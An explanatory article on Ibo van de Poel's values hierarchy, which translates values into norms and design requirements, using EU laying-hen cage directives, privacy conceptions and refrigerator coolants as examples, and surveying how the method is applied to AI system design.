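# Van de Poel's values hierarchy: translating values into design requirements

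## The problem the values hierarchy addresses, and its three levels

The values hierarchy is a design tool that links an abstract value, such as privacy or animal welfare, to the concrete properties that engineers give a product. Ibo van de Poel, professor of ethics and technology at Delft University of Technology, set it out in a 2013 book chapter, "Translating Values into Design Requirements". It is a tree diagram with values at the top, norms in the middle, and design requirements at the bottom. Norms state what respecting a value calls for in a particular situation.

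### Value sensitive design and the Delft tradition

The values hierarchy belongs to a line of work that starts from the claim that technology is not neutral. How people build a device, and not only how they use it, makes some outcomes more likely than others, so designers take a position on values whether or not they mean to. The best-known response is value sensitive design (VSD), which Batya Friedman and colleagues were developing in human–computer interaction by the mid-1990s. In *Value Sensitive Design and Information Systems*, Friedman, Kahn and Borning present VSD as a way to account for human values throughout the design process and divide the work into three kinds of investigation.

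In a conceptual investigation, designers work out whom a technology affects, which values are at stake and what those values mean in this case. In an empirical investigation, they use interviews, surveys or observation to find out what the people affected need and fear. In a technical investigation, according to the Public Sphere Project's *Value Sensitive Design*, designers can assess which values an existing mechanism supports, or start with a value and look for a mechanism that would support it. The order of these investigations is not fixed. In *Designing for Human Rights in AI*, Aizenberg and van den Hoven (2020) give the example of a first prototype that reveals an unnoticed tension between values and sends the designers back to conceptual work.

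In VSD, designers also consider people other than the system's users. Direct stakeholders are those who interact with the system, such as a nurse who enters patient records at a hospital. Indirect stakeholders, such as the patients described in those records, may never use the system but still be greatly affected by it.

At Delft, "design for values" became the umbrella term for VSD and related approaches, including value-based engineering and privacy-by-design. According to van de Poel (2024), in *Design for values*, these approaches share a concern with moral values in particular, which designers should address early and keep in view throughout. He disagrees with VSD about what counts as a value, which matters for the top level of the hierarchy. Friedman and her co-author David Hendry define values roughly as what people find important in life, with an emphasis on morality. Van de Poel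 accepts this as a working definition but observes that some people find it important to treat others differently because of their race or gender, and that this does not make discrimination morally valuable. For him, a value is something people have reason to value. What stakeholders tell a designer is therefore open to scrutiny, though he suggests collective deliberation rather than leaving the decision to designers or their clients.

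### From "privacy" to something an engineer can build

Hardly anyone opposes privacy or safety, but an engineer has to turn these values into something specific, such as a database with certain access rules. The Delft Design for Values Institute's *From Vague Social / Ethical Values to Concrete Design Requirements* (2018), a report of a lecture by van de Poel, uses a case from Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher of information technology, to show how the same instruction can lead to quite different software. A hospital asks designers to build privacy protection into its patient records. They write software that shows each data field only to staff authorized to see it. A critic who thinks of privacy as control over information about oneself might instead want a system that by default gives access only to the patient.

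Van de Poel had taken up the subject in a 2010 talk on four challenges for VSD. The 2013 chapter, which appeared in the Springer volume *Philosophy and Engineering*, offered engineers a systematic way of getting from the value to the requirement. His diagnosis, as van de Poel restates it, is that values are too general and abstract to guide design directly. Someone has to translate them for the case at hand, and this translation he calls specification. (Saying what a value means in general, apart from any one project, is a separate task that he calls conceptualisation.)

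### The three levels in a hen house

One of van de Poel's own examples, in the chapter and again in the 2018 lecture, is housing for laying hens. The value is animal welfare. One level down come norms, which say what respecting that value calls for in a hen house: a hen should have enough living space, and there should be laying nests. These are already about hens and eggs and not about animals at large, but a builder still cannot cut wire mesh to "enough". The bottom level supplies measurements. Each hen gets at least 450 cm² of floor, and the housing is at least 40 cm high over at least 65% of its area. An inspector with a tape measure can check both. (450 cm² is a square with sides of about 21 cm, or less than three-quarters of a sheet of A4 paper.)

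Van de Poel allows sublevels within each of the three levels, and some norms can interpret a value much more specifically than others. In architecture, one norm for the value of beauty might be that a building should please the eye. Another norm, that it should follow the rules of classicism, assumes a particular view of what beauty is.

The hen figures match those in European law. The Council of the European Communities' *Council Directive 88/166/EEC* (1988) set minimum standards for battery cages, including the same 450 cm² and the same height of 40 cm over 65% of the cage, with no point lower than 35 cm. The rules applied to new cages from 1988 and to all battery cages from 1995. The ministers expected to revisit them, since the directive required the European Commission to report before 1993 on scientific developments in hen welfare.

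The Council of the European Union's *Council Directive 1999/74/EC* (1999) made the revision. It raised the required floor area in plain battery cages, which it called "unenriched", to 550 cm² from 2003 and left the height rule unchanged. It also banned installing new cages of this type from 2003 and keeping hens in them from 2012. Producers could switch to larger "enriched" cages with some furniture, or to cage-free housing, which the law calls "alternative systems".

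| Housing | Dates | Floor per hen | Height | Nests, litter, perches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battery cage, 1988 directive | New cages from 1988, all from 1995 | 450 cm² | 40 cm over 65% of the area, 35 cm minimum | No rule |
| Unenriched cage, 1999 directive | 2003 to the end of 2011 | 550 cm² | Same as 1988 | No rule |
| Enriched cage, 1999 directive | From 2002 | 750 cm², of which 600 cm² usable | 45 cm above the usable area, 20 cm elsewhere | All three |
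| Alternative system, 1999 directive | New systems from 2002, all from 2007 | About 1,110 cm² usable (nine hens per m²) | 45 cm above the usable area | All three, with one nest for every seven hens |

Van de Poel's norm "a hen should have enough living space" fits every row of this table. Its wording can stay the same while the space requirement under it rises from 450 cm² in the old battery cage to 750 cm² in the enriched one. Van de Poel counts this as one of the ways in which values change over time, with the value persisting while its specification shifts. The same happened with safety when shipbuilders went from steel to plastics and composites.

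Some of the changes in 1999 instead added norms under the value of animal welfare, one level above the measurements. The 1988 directive has no rule on nests, litter or perches, which the Council then began to require. Van de Poel's diagram combines the two periods. It uses a floor area from the 1988 law and a norm about nests that European law adopted only eleven years later. This does no harm in a teaching example, but it shows that a revised law can alter a hierarchy at more than one level, and that one has to look at the diagram to see which.

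### Reading upwards: for the sake of what?

Designers can also build the hierarchy from the bottom up, by taking an existing requirement and asking what it is for. The 450 cm² requirement exists for the sake of living space, and living space is required for the sake of animal welfare. Van de Poel recommends this approach for recovering norms and values that nobody has put into words, and he expects designers to go back and forth between working up from requirements and down from values.

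The upward question has a less tidy answer for the 1988 directive than one would expect from the lecture's diagram. The ministers gave two reasons in the preamble for common minimum standards. Battery cages may in certain cases cause "unnecessary and excessive suffering", and differences between national laws may distort competition in the egg market. The 450 cm² requirement therefore serves two purposes. The second has nothing to do with the hens' welfare, because almost any number would serve it as long as every country used the same one.

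The 2013 chapter distinguishes four relations that "for the sake of" can cover, and Aizenberg and van den Hoven reproduce them. The egg directives contain plausible examples of each, although neither sorts its provisions this way.

1. The lower element is a means to the higher one. The 1988 rules require that hens have fresh water at all times, and two nipple drinkers within reach of each cage are a means to that.
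2. The lower element is a goal, and achieving it contributes to achieving the higher one. Enough living space is something to aim at, and a hen that has it is better off, though space alone does not amount to welfare.
3. The lower element enables the higher one without contributing to it directly. The 1999 directive requires aisles at least 90 cm wide between tiers of enriched cages. No hen lives better because of a wide aisle as such, but people can get in to inspect the birds.
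4. The lower element removes an obstacle to the higher one. Under the 1999 rules, fans and feeding machinery must make as little noise as possible, because noise disturbs hens.

Sorting requirements this way can keep designers from overrating a design. A requirement of the third kind achieves nothing unless something else also happens. A wide aisle, for example, doesn't improve welfare if nobody inspects the barn, so listing it as a direct contribution would overstate what the barn does for welfare. Some cases are open to argument, such as litter, which could count as a means to pecking and scratching or as something that enables them. Aizenberg and van den Hoven leave it to the stakeholders in each project to work out which relation holds and why.

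The relation is also antisymmetric, meaning that two different elements cannot each be there for the sake of the other. The floor area is there for the sake of living space, and nobody wants hens to have living space for the sake of 450 cm² of floor. Without this property, the diagram would have no top or bottom. A cage maker who defines "enough living space" as whatever passes the 450 cm² test has reversed the relation.

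At the 2018 lecture, a listener asked how one can argue that a value such as privacy matters. According to the Delft Design for Values Institute's account, Van de Poel replied that one has to appeal to other values; privacy might matter because it is a precondition for moral autonomy. Either this upward questioning ends in a most fundamental value, for which there is no further argument, or the values form a network in which they justify one another. The second possibility is hard to reconcile with the antisymmetry of the for-the-sake-of relation. If two values support each other, it seems that the support cannot be that relation, and it cannot be shown in this kind of diagram. This may not matter much for a design project, since engineers can usually start from values that the parties already accept.

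### Why the downward step is not a deduction

A person can accept one level of a values hierarchy and reject the level below it without self-contradiction, so the lower level is not deduced from the higher one. Someone wholly committed to animal welfare can think 450 cm² of floor per caged hen a disgrace, and the Council itself later kept the value but changed the number. One could make the step logically valid by adding a premise, say that a caged hen fares acceptably if and only if she has 450 cm² of floor. But that premise then contains all the judgement, and somebody has to defend it with evidence about hens and a view of what counts as acceptable. Specification adds this information, which is not part of the meaning of "welfare".

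Aizenberg and van den Hoven make the same point about privacy. In one setting, the people concerned may take privacy to mean informed consent, confidentiality and a right to have their data erased. In another, those norms may be insufficient or irrelevant, and even within the first setting people can reject the list. Aizenberg and van den Hoven see this as an advantage of the hierarchy, because the parties can use the diagram to dispute a particular link between a norm and a value and propose a change, where otherwise they might only assure each other that they all care about privacy. That seems right, but it leaves open what makes one specification better than another. If the step from one level down to the next is not a logical deduction, it has to be justified by some other standard, and van de Poel proposes separate tests for the adequacy of a norm and of a requirement.

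### The objection that one should not design the cage

Another listener at the 2018 lecture questioned the example itself, suggesting that a designer who cares how hens live should perhaps refuse to design battery cages and look for an alternative instead. According to the Delft Design for Values Institute, Van de Poel agreed that the choice of what to build matters morally, but said that his method has a different starting point and does not cover that choice.

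In this example the concession is large. The lecture's design task was a chicken husbandry system, which could mean a cage or a barn. The value and both norms also leave that choice open. The cage appears only in the design requirements at the bottom, whose figures match a law that deals only with battery cages. Someone who reads the diagram downwards goes from welfare to space to square centimetres without seeing where anyone chose a cage. The hierarchy could accommodate the objector, because a designer of cage-free housing could keep the top two levels and write different requirements beneath them, such as nine hens per square metre and one nest for every seven hens. But nothing in the procedure prompts anyone to do this. The upward question comes closest, if someone asks it about the cage and not just its dimensions. The 1988 preamble provides an answer, which is that battery cages make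 a very large contribution to the productivity of egg farming. That makes a competing consideration explicit without settling how much it should weigh against the hens' welfare.

In July 2026, the European Commission announced that it intends to phase out cages for laying hens in response to the citizens' initiative "End the Cage Age", and promised a proposal by the end of the year (Fitto, Hansen and Várhelyi, *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Fitto, Commissioner Hansen and Commissioner Várhelyi*, 2026). About 135 million hens, 34.5% of the EU flock, lived in enriched cages in 2025, according to FarmingUK's *EU egg producers could have until 2040 to abandon cages* (2026). The leaked draft described in that article would give existing cage farms twelve years to convert, or until 2040 if the law takes effect in 2028, while new or refurbished units would have to be cage-free within a year.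 The text may still change before the Commission presents it, which is expected on 9 December 2026.

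## How a value is turned into norms and requirements

### Saying what the value means

Designers have to conceptualise a value, or settle what it means, before they can specify it for a project. Van de Poel illustrates this step with an e-health app and three conceptions of informational privacy from the moral and legal literature.

If privacy is secrecy, information about a person is private as long as others do not know it. The designers then collect only the personal data the app needs to work, store it anonymously where they can, and delete it after some time. If privacy is control over who gets one's data and for what purpose, the app may hold a good deal of data, but its users must be able to decide what to share and with whom. This is the idea behind informed consent in the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. The designers then need an interface in which users can make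 and revise these choices, and a database structure that keeps track of them. The third conception, Nissenbaum's "contextual integrity", ties privacy to the norms of the setting. Most people find it fitting that their doctor sees their medical data and their employer does not. On this view, the designers have to establish such norms beforehand and build the app so that data can flow only as those norms allow.

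These designs overlap, but a team cannot always combine all three. For example, a log of every consent decision is itself personal data, so a team that aims at secrecy would rather not keep one. A user who agrees to share her blood pressure readings with her employer has exercised control, but the transfer may still breach the norms of medical care.

Van de Poel argues that a conception of a value can fail because it does not explain why the value is worth having, or because it clashes with other moral beliefs. His example is freedom in the design of car seat belts. If freedom is the absence of any constraint, a car that will not start until the driver buckles up violates it. But few people want a life without constraints or commitments, so this conception seems to miss what is good about freedom. If freedom is a precondition for making one's own considered choices, a warning buzzer helps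 a driver who has forgotten the belt. Even the car that requires a buckled belt to start may be compatible with the freedom of someone who chose it, or who endorses a law that requires it.

### From a value to norms

Calling an app private or a chemical plant safe evaluates it, whereas a norm prescribes what someone should do. In his 2013 chapter, van de Poel connects the two with the bridging principle that if something is valuable, there is reason to respond to it positively. In his lecture slides, he uses the same link to test whether a property is a value. A property is a value for a thing in a given context if and only if having that property corresponds to a pro tanto reason for a favourable attitude towards the thing. For a car, being safe passes this test, being dangerous fails, and being red probably fails too.

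"Pro tanto" means "as far as this goes". Furlan, in *Principlism, Uncodifiability, and the Problem of Specification*, explains that a pro tanto reason keeps its force even when other considerations outweigh it. The bridging principle therefore gives designers much less than a norm. If privacy is valuable, an app's designers have some reason to respond to it, but they do not yet know whether to delete the data after a month or to ask for consent. Van de Poel adds two tests to close this gap. Each norm must be an appropriate response to the value, and the norms together must be a sufficient one.

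One can apply both tests to a larger hierarchy in van de Poel's slides, for fuel made from crops. He divides the top value, sustainability, into justice between generations, justice within the present generation, and care for nature. Seven norms and sixteen requirements come below these. One norm under justice within the present generation is to avoid a further rise in food prices. This is an appropriate response, since higher food prices harm the poor most. It is not sufficient, because a fuel could have no effect on food prices while the people who grow the crop work in miserable conditions. The hierarchy therefore includes another norm, about just reward, with a requirement that farmers' working conditions should not deteriorate.

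Sufficiency is harder to establish than appropriateness. Designers can examine each norm and judge whether it fits the value, but to judge whether the list is complete, they have to think of every norm it might be missing. Furlan argues that no finite set of rules captures how a moral property such as kindness depends on ordinary facts. If he is right, no list of norms fully captures justice either. Van de Poel can accept that, because his norms need to suffice only for one design task in one context, where fewer things can go wrong. This reply is weaker when a product comes to be used in settings its designers did not anticipate.

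### From norms to requirements

In the next step, designers make the norm more specific by adding details about its scope, its goals and the means of achieving them. In Van de Poel's example, the general norm is that a chemical plant should be safe. The requirement is to minimize the probability of fatal accidents (the goal) when people operate the plant appropriately (the scope) by adding redundant safety valves (the means). Some requirements add only one or two of these three details.

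A requirement is adequate if meeting it counts as an instance of meeting the norm. Van de Poel does not reject the requirement to minimize fatal accidents merely because safety also covers non-fatal injuries. If statistics for this type of plant show that fatal and non-fatal accidents rise and fall together, then minimizing one minimizes the other, and the requirement is adequate. If they do not, the designers need a further requirement about injuries. The same wording can thus be adequate for one type of installation and inadequate for another. The scope clause is also questionable, since a plant can meet this requirement and still be deadly when a tired operator runs it.

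The fuel hierarchy shows how designers can fix an inadequate requirement. To keep food prices down, the crop should be non-edible. But farmers could still grow a non-edible crop in place of wheat, so van de Poel adds that it should not compete for agricultural land and other inputs. Other requirements at the bottom of this hierarchy, such as "competitive price", are still too vague to design from and would need to be specified further.

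Van de Poel took both the three kinds of added content and the test from the moral philosopher Henry Richardson. Richardson wanted a way to apply general principles that did not depend on deducing answers from them or on weighing them by intuition. According to Furlan, he sets three conditions for one norm to specify another:

1. Everything that satisfies the specific norm, taken as absolute, also satisfies the general norm, taken the same way.
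2. The specific norm adds substance, such as who should act, where, when or by what means, and does not simply create an exception.
3. The additions are relevant to the general norm.

In medical ethics, for instance, respect for autonomy can become a duty to follow the advance directives of patients who are no longer competent. Richardson's conditions connect norms with other norms. A design does not satisfy a value such as privacy in the yes-or-no way it satisfies a rule, which is presumably why van de Poel needs a bridging principle and separate tests for the step from value to norm.

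Furlan thinks that Richardson cannot consistently require the specific norm to stay within the general one and also expect specification to resolve conflicts by changing what the norms contain. In engineering the tension looks mild. A requirement for redundant valves excludes some other ways of making a plant safe, but it permits nothing that the norm of safety forbids. Furlan also objects that people can specify a principle in many ways and need some method of comparing the results. This objection is harder to answer, because Van de Poel's tests eliminate inadequate specifications without ranking the adequate ones, so two rival sets of requirements can both pass.

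### The missing level

In a friendly criticism, the Delft Design for Values Institute's blog post on the 2018 lecture points out that Van de Poel talked at length about competing conceptions of a value, but then showed a diagram with no place for them. The post proposes a fourth level for conceptualisation, and raises the question of whether a different conception of animal welfare would have led to different norms for the hen house.

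An extra level helps only if designers have a good conception to put there. Veluwenkamp and Van den Hoven (2023), in *Design for values and conceptual engineering*, therefore turn to conceptual engineering, the branch of philosophy about assessing and improving concepts. They offer designers a method for comparing existing conceptions of a value and developing new ones, and apply it to freedom on social networks. They use democracy to show why the choice of conception matters. A social media platform for deliberative democracy needs a different architecture from one for direct democracy, so a team cannot choose an architecture knowing only that the platform should support democracy.

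Van de Poel's method includes conceptualisation, which he already defines in the 2013 chapter. One reason to keep it out of the chain of levels is that the lines in the diagram mean "for the sake of", and if privacy simply is control over one's data, nobody seeks that control for the sake of privacy. In the fuel hierarchy, though, van de Poel does roughly what the blog's author asks for. He gives a separate row to the division of sustainability into two kinds of justice and care for nature, which explains what sustainability consists in. The notation can therefore include conceptions, and designers would benefit from adding them. Otherwise two teams can both write "privacy" at the top of the e-health diagram without noticing that they are designing for different things.

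### Are values settled before design begins?

In *Values as hypotheses*, JafariNaimi, Nathan and Hargraves (2015) object to separating values from action. Following the American pragmatist John Dewey, they hold that a value is hypothetical until designers confirm it through what they do. According to the summary in the University of Washington's *Values as Hypotheses*, they criticize a two-step logic in which designers first try to understand values better and then apply them. The same value can prove valuable in one design and not in another, so designers should start from a problematic situation and work out what action it requires.

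This is a fair objection to anyone who fills in a values hierarchy once, from the top down. Van de Poel expects designers to work in both directions, and to use prototyping and later monitoring to discover values they missed. One of his examples supports the critics. People felt that Google Glass, a pair of smart glasses with a camera, intruded on their privacy even when the wearer was not recording. A designer who thought of privacy only as a matter of information would have found nothing wrong, and only the device itself revealed that spatial privacy was also at stake. In the commentary *Value Change and Technological Design*, van der Weij, Steinert, van de Poel and colleagues concede that existing approaches tend to establish the relevant values and their meaning at one point in the process, as if they were static.

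Van de Poel and JafariNaimi and colleagues still disagree to some extent. When a design goes wrong, van de Poel's designers can revise a requirement, a norm or their conception of the value, and they can add values, but the value remains the standard for the levels below it. For JafariNaimi and colleagues, the value itself is being tested. Van de Poel's test for values brings him closer to them, because it applies to a thing in a context, and a property that gives a reason for approval in one context might give none in another. But his distinction between what people value and what they have reason to value is worth keeping, because a product can succeed in use and please everyone who buys it while harming people who never agreed to it. If success in action is to confirm a value, someone has to decide what counts as success, and that seems to require a value that is not being tested at the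 same time.

### Locating a disagreement

Since several specifications can be adequate, people who accept the whole method may still reach different requirements. Van de Poel says stakeholders can disagree on four points: whether a value is relevant to the design task, how important it is compared with other values, which conception of it is best, and how to specify it for the task. Suppose a manufacturer plans a lighter car, which would use less energy but be harder to fit with airbags and anti-lock brakes. One critic may deny that sustainability is relevant to the design, while another accepts that it is but ranks safety higher. People who agree on the ranking may still dispute what sustainability means, or whether low weight is the right way to specify it for a car.

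At the 2018 lecture, van de Poel suggested using the hierarchy to map such differences and find where the parties disagree. If each party draws its own diagram, a dispute about relevance shows up as a value that appears in one diagram but not another, and a dispute about specification shows up as a difference lower down. The diagram is less useful for the other two kinds of dispute. A difference in conception stays hidden unless the parties write their conceptions in. Relative importance does not appear because the branches carry no weights, so two people with identical diagrams can still disagree about which branch should take priority.

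Once the parties know where they differ, they can look for a design that all of them accept. In one VSD method, designers include features that most stakeholders want ("value flows") and avoid those that some strongly oppose ("value dams"). The parties can also negotiate, though van de Poel warns that a compromise may reflect the views of the powerful and neglect marginalized groups or future generations. Or they can deliberate and reach what the political philosopher John Rawls called an overlapping consensus, in which they agree on design requirements but still disagree, to some extent, about the values above them.

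### When the values themselves conflict

Even a designer working alone would have to choose between a lighter car and a safer one. Van de Poel describes four strategies for such conflicts: optimizing, satisficing, respecification and innovation.

In optimizing, designers put the values on a common scale and pick the design with the highest weighted total. Van de Poel's slides compare three designs on privacy, with a weight of 3, and explainability, with a weight of 2. Design A scores 5 on privacy and 1 on explainability, for a total of 3 × 5 + 2 × 1 = 17. Design B scores 3 on both, for a total of 15, and design C scores 2 and 5, for a total of 16, so the designers would pick A. If they raised the weight of explainability to 3, they would pick C, which would get 21 points against 18 for each of the others, and the calculation can't be used to determine which weights are right.

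If designers drop the numbers and only rank the designs on each value, a theorem by the economist Kenneth Arrow limits how they can combine the rankings. With at least two values and three designs, no general rule can produce an overall ranking from them and also meet a few modest conditions, such as that no single value determines the result and that the order of two designs does not depend on whether a third is available. Van de Poel would use trade-offs late in the process, after designers have excluded options that violate clear moral obligations and have tried to invent better ones.

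Satisficing means accepting a design that is good enough on every value. Van de Poel's example is the household refrigerator, whose manufacturers had to replace the coolant CFC 12 when governments banned CFCs in the 1990s. Engineers specified safety as nonflammability, health as nontoxicity, and sustainability largely as a short atmospheric lifetime. Safety and sustainability conflict in this case because more hydrogen in the coolant molecule shortens its atmospheric lifetime but makes it more flammable. The engineers McLinden and Didion in effect set a threshold for each property, and of the main candidates only the coolant HFC 134a met all three.

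Environmental groups considered the threshold for sustainability too lenient, since HFC 134a contributes far more to global warming than flammable coolants do. Greenpeace persuaded a former East German manufacturer to use a flammable coolant, and the German certification institute TÜV approved the refrigerator as safe. Other German producers, and later other European ones, switched to coolants such as propane and isobutane. They still valued safety, but now specified it as a low risk of explosion for the whole refrigerator rather than as the use of a nonflammable coolant.

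This approach, respecification, can work because the conflict is usually between specifications of the values rather than between the values themselves. The new requirement for refrigerators is not a narrower version of the old one, but it only needs to specify safety adequately. It is arguably better than the old one because it addresses the explosions and fires that hurt people, rather than flammability itself. Someone could object that manufacturers accepted a small risk where a non-flammable coolant had posed none. Van de Poel warns that respecification may relax a value too much.

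He also applies respecification to the conflict between privacy and explainability. If privacy means collecting no personal data, it may conflict with explainability, but if it means collecting data only with consent, it does not. Van de Poel suggests arguing about such choices in terms of a value behind both, such as moral autonomy. However, his 2024 chapter presents secrecy and consent as parts of rival conceptions of privacy, not as two specifications of one conception. A team that moves from secrecy to consent has then changed its conception of privacy, and it needs a better reason for this than removing a conflict.

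The best-known Dutch example of innovation is the storm surge barrier in the Oosterschelde, an estuary in Zeeland. After a flood killed more than 1,800 people in 1953, the government planned to dam the estuary. From the late 1960s, environmentalists and fishermen opposed the plan because a dam would have destroyed the tidal saltwater ecosystem. The fishermen proposed raising the dikes instead. In 1972, students from Delft and Wageningen worked out an alternative, a barrier that normally stays open and closes when a flood threatens. The Dutch completed it in 1986. In a 2020 lecture described in the Amsterdam Economic Board's *Value hierarchy*, van de Poel used the barrier to argue that designers should not avoid conflicting demands, because these can lead to a new type of product.

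The barrier that the students added as an option did reasonably well on both values, but a closed dam would have been safer and higher dikes would have been better for the ecology. Doorn (2018) points out in *Values in water* that such innovation still involves normative choices about which values matter and when a design safeguards them effectively. In Zeeland, someone had to decide that the barrier was safe enough, even though a dam would have been safer.

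## Values hierarchies in the design of AI systems

Van de Poel developed the hierarchy using examples such as hen houses, chemical plants and fuels, whose requirements are mostly physical properties. Since the late 2010s, researchers have applied it to AI systems, where a requirement may concern which data a program can use or when it should send a patient to a doctor. They have mostly kept the three levels but put very different content in them, especially in the middle one.

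### Human rights at the top

Aizenberg and van den Hoven take the top level of their hierarchy from the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights. They treat its provisions as moral values rather than as law, so designers may arrive at requirements that go beyond current law. Human dignity is at the root, with freedom, equality, solidarity and the right to life below it. The next level down holds the values usually discussed in AI ethics: non-discrimination, privacy, transparency and safety.

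Dignity is even harder to define than animal welfare, so Aizenberg and van den Hoven approach it through its violations, following the philosopher Moshe Halbertal. A person suffers humiliation when she becomes helpless or loses control over how others represent her, as when an opaque algorithm makes a biased decision about her. She suffers instrumentalization when others treat her as an exchangeable means, and they see mass data collection for advertising as an example. The third violation, the rejection of one's gift, makes a person superfluous, and automation may do this to whole communities of workers.

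Some lower values in the resulting diagram serve more than one higher value, so it is no longer a simple tree. Privacy supports both freedom and equality, and transparency supports both freedom and solidarity. This is useful to a team under pressure to relax a privacy requirement, because the diagram shows that doing so would weaken support for both freedom and equality.

The stakeholders in each project have to work out the norms and requirements below the values. In Aizenberg and van den Hoven's privacy example, informed consent becomes a positive opt-in, so the system processes personal data only after the person has explicitly agreed. Confidentiality becomes homomorphic encryption, a family of techniques for computing on data that stay encrypted. The right to erasure also has its own design requirement.

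Confidentiality and the right to erasure are less specific than they seem. An encrypted computation can still produce a result, such as a prediction that someone is ill, that reveals what the encryption was meant to hide. If a model has learned from a person's data, designers must decide whether erasing the data means only deleting that person's record or also retraining the model.

Design requirements can also reserve tasks for people. Aizenberg and van den Hoven imagine a university that wants an algorithm to advise students on their courses. Software may be good at recommending a curriculum that fits a student's specialization and grades. But a counselor who meets students in person also builds trust, helps them find interests they had not considered and supports them when they are anxious. A team that looked only at the recommendations would automate the whole job and lose these benefits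 without noticing. Adequate requirements might instead leave part of the advising to a human.

Aizenberg and van den Hoven address whether a system should be built at all, and they go further than van de Poel did when a listener objected to his example of battery cages. They say that if no available implementation satisfies an important norm, designers can trace upwards to see which values and rights would lack support, and that responsible design then means recognizing that AI would do harm in that setting. The upward reading did not have this use in van de Poel's hen house example. But this use depends on someone having the authority to stop the project, and Aizenberg and van den Hoven leave open who selects the stakeholders and how anyone can tell that they agree.

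Ilse Verdiesen's 2017 values hierarchy for autonomous weapons starts with accountability. Under it she puts two norms, transparency of decision-making and insight into the algorithm. To meet the first, the weapon should display its decision tree, its sensor images and the variables it used, such as the expected collateral damage of different attacks. To meet the second, it should have a screen that shows the algorithm in readable form and a way to download any changes made by its machine learning, so that a war tribunal, for instance, could examine them. In van de Poel's terms, these features only enable accountability, since a tribunal or some other body still has to look at the records and be able to act on them.

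### A ready-made set of norms

Umbrello and van de Poel (2021), in *Mapping value sensitive design onto AI for social good principles*, do not leave the middle level entirely to each project. They fill it with seven principles that the philosopher Luciano Floridi and colleagues had drawn up for "AI for social good", meaning AI projects with a beneficial social purpose:

1. *Falsifiability and incremental deployment*: state requirements that a test could show to be unmet, and release the system in steps.
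2. *Safeguards against the manipulation of predictors*: prevent people who know which inputs matter from gaming the system.
3. *Receiver-contextualised intervention*: fit what the system does to its users' abilities, preferences and goals, and give them options.
4. *Receiver-contextualised explanation and transparent purposes*: explain the system in terms that its audience can follow, and make its aims clear.
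5. *Privacy protection and data subject consent*: respect people's wishes about how the system stores and processes their data.
6. *Situational fairness*: avoid biased datasets, and remove variables that are irrelevant to the outcome, along with proxies for them.
7. *Human-friendly semanticisation*: do not let automation impose meanings that make no sense to people or narrow their own ability to interpret things.

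A fixed list of values helps designers catch typical problems with AI that the stakeholders in a workshop never mention. Umbrello and van de Poel accept that a list can also miss what matters in a particular case, so they want designers to add values from the context.

The list does not fit neatly into the middle level, because some of its norms overlap with values. Umbrello and van de Poel take four values for AI from an EU expert group: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability. Fairness then appears again among the norms. Privacy is part of a norm here, although Aizenberg and van den Hoven treat it as a value. Because "protect privacy" looks like an instruction, a team that finds it already among the norms may go straight to requirements without settling whether privacy means secrecy or control.

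### Values to promote and values to respect

Umbrello and van de Poel also distinguish between values that a design promotes and values that it respects. They draw the promoted values from the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals, such as good health and well-being. Promoted values usually become criteria that the design should meet as far as possible. Respected values, such as the four from the EU expert group, usually become constraints that any acceptable design must meet.

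The distinction affects which values designers may trade off against each other. In a weighted total, a large gain in public health can make up for a loss of privacy, but if privacy is a constraint, designers must reject any design that violates it, however much good it does. Umbrello and van de Poel worry about "ethical white-washing", in which a company cites a UN goal to legitimize a system that fails basic ethical principles. Their distinction makes that harder, but many constraints still need a threshold. For example, a postal code narrows a person down to a smaller group than a city name does, and someone has to decide how small a group is acceptable.

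They build the distinction into a four-phase process that designers repeat as needed, and illustrate it with Corona Datenspende ("corona data donation"). The Robert Koch Institute, Germany's federal institute for disease control, launched this app in April 2020. Volunteers shared data such as heart rate, body temperature and sleep, along with their age, weight and postal code. The institute looked for signs of infection, such as a raised resting heart rate, and mapped them by postal code.

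In the first phase, designers analyse the context, which in this case was a conflict between protecting public health and reopening the economy. In the second, they identify values to promote, values to respect and any others that the context raises. The app promotes health. One worry raised by the context was that employers or public transport companies might require people to use the app, making a voluntary app compulsory in practice.

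Umbrello and van de Poel use the values hierarchy in the third phase, when designers formulate requirements. They draw one branch, with non-maleficence (the prevention of harm) at the top, privacy protection and situational fairness as its norms, and technical requirements at the bottom. They mention pseudonyms, local storage and the automatic deletion of data after a certain period as technical choices that can address privacy. The institute already labelled the data with pseudonyms, but someone might still have been able to re-identify a donor.

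The fourth phase is prototyping. Some harms come from how people behave, and designers can hardly predict these without a trial. For instance, sixty Dutch scientists and experts warned in an open letter that people with a tracing app might feel safe and keep less distance from others. Umbrello and van de Poel recommend starting with very small trials and scaling up, much as researchers do with new drugs. They extend this phase over the system's whole life because a system that keeps learning may lose values its designers built in.

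Umbrello and van de Poel reconstructed this design after the fact. The Robert Koch Institute did not use their method, and it released the app directly because of the crisis. The example therefore shows that the method's terms can describe an existing app, but not that the method would have led to a better one. It also mixes two kinds of app. Umbrello and van de Poel call Datenspende a contact-tracing app, but the app they describe maps symptoms by region. Several of the dangers they discuss, such as people switching off their phones to hide whom they have met, arise only with apps that trace individuals. The two kinds of app would need different requirements, so an analysis that is supposed to depend on context should distinguish them.

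### From requirements to acceptable ranges

Ziegfeld, Kox and colleagues adapt van de Poel's hierarchy in *Aligning AI Systems with Human Values*, a 2025 conference paper from the Dutch research organization TNO. They object that the hierarchy does not model how values affect one another over time and offers little practical guidance on how to get its contents from stakeholders. They also want ranges within which an AI system can act on its own, rather than fixed requirements.

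The test case is Aerial, an app for people with the lung disease COPD. It estimates the risk of a flare-up from a twelve-item questionnaire and sensors for blood oxygen, lung function and temperature, then gives advice. The app puts pressure on the health service if it sends patients to the doctor too readily, and patients suffer if it waits too long.

Ziegfeld and colleagues held a focus group with health professionals and two patients, and wrote three scenarios based on the participants' dilemmas. Three people who worked at the researchers' institute discussed the scenarios in a two-hour workshop, from which the researchers drew ten values. They analysed three of these further: patient autonomy, patient well-being and pressure on healthcare. Using the literature, they broke each one down into "contributors", measurable factors such as pain or stress that raise or lower it.

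In this version, contributors replace norms. A norm such as "keep the patient's pain low" prescribes what someone should do, whereas "pain reduces well-being" is a causal claim that a study could refute. The bottom level is prescriptive again. In a second workshop, a pharmacist, a pediatric nurse and a rehabilitation doctor who has COPD chose the three most important contributors. They then placed colored chips on five-point scales to mark when the app may recommend home care without medication, self-treatment with medication, or contacting a professional the same day.

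The participants immediately corrected the researchers' prepared cards by adding shortness of breath, which matters more in COPD than the pain the cards listed. They also agreed that when contributors point to different advice, the most cautious advice should take precedence, and that a shortage of staff should not count.

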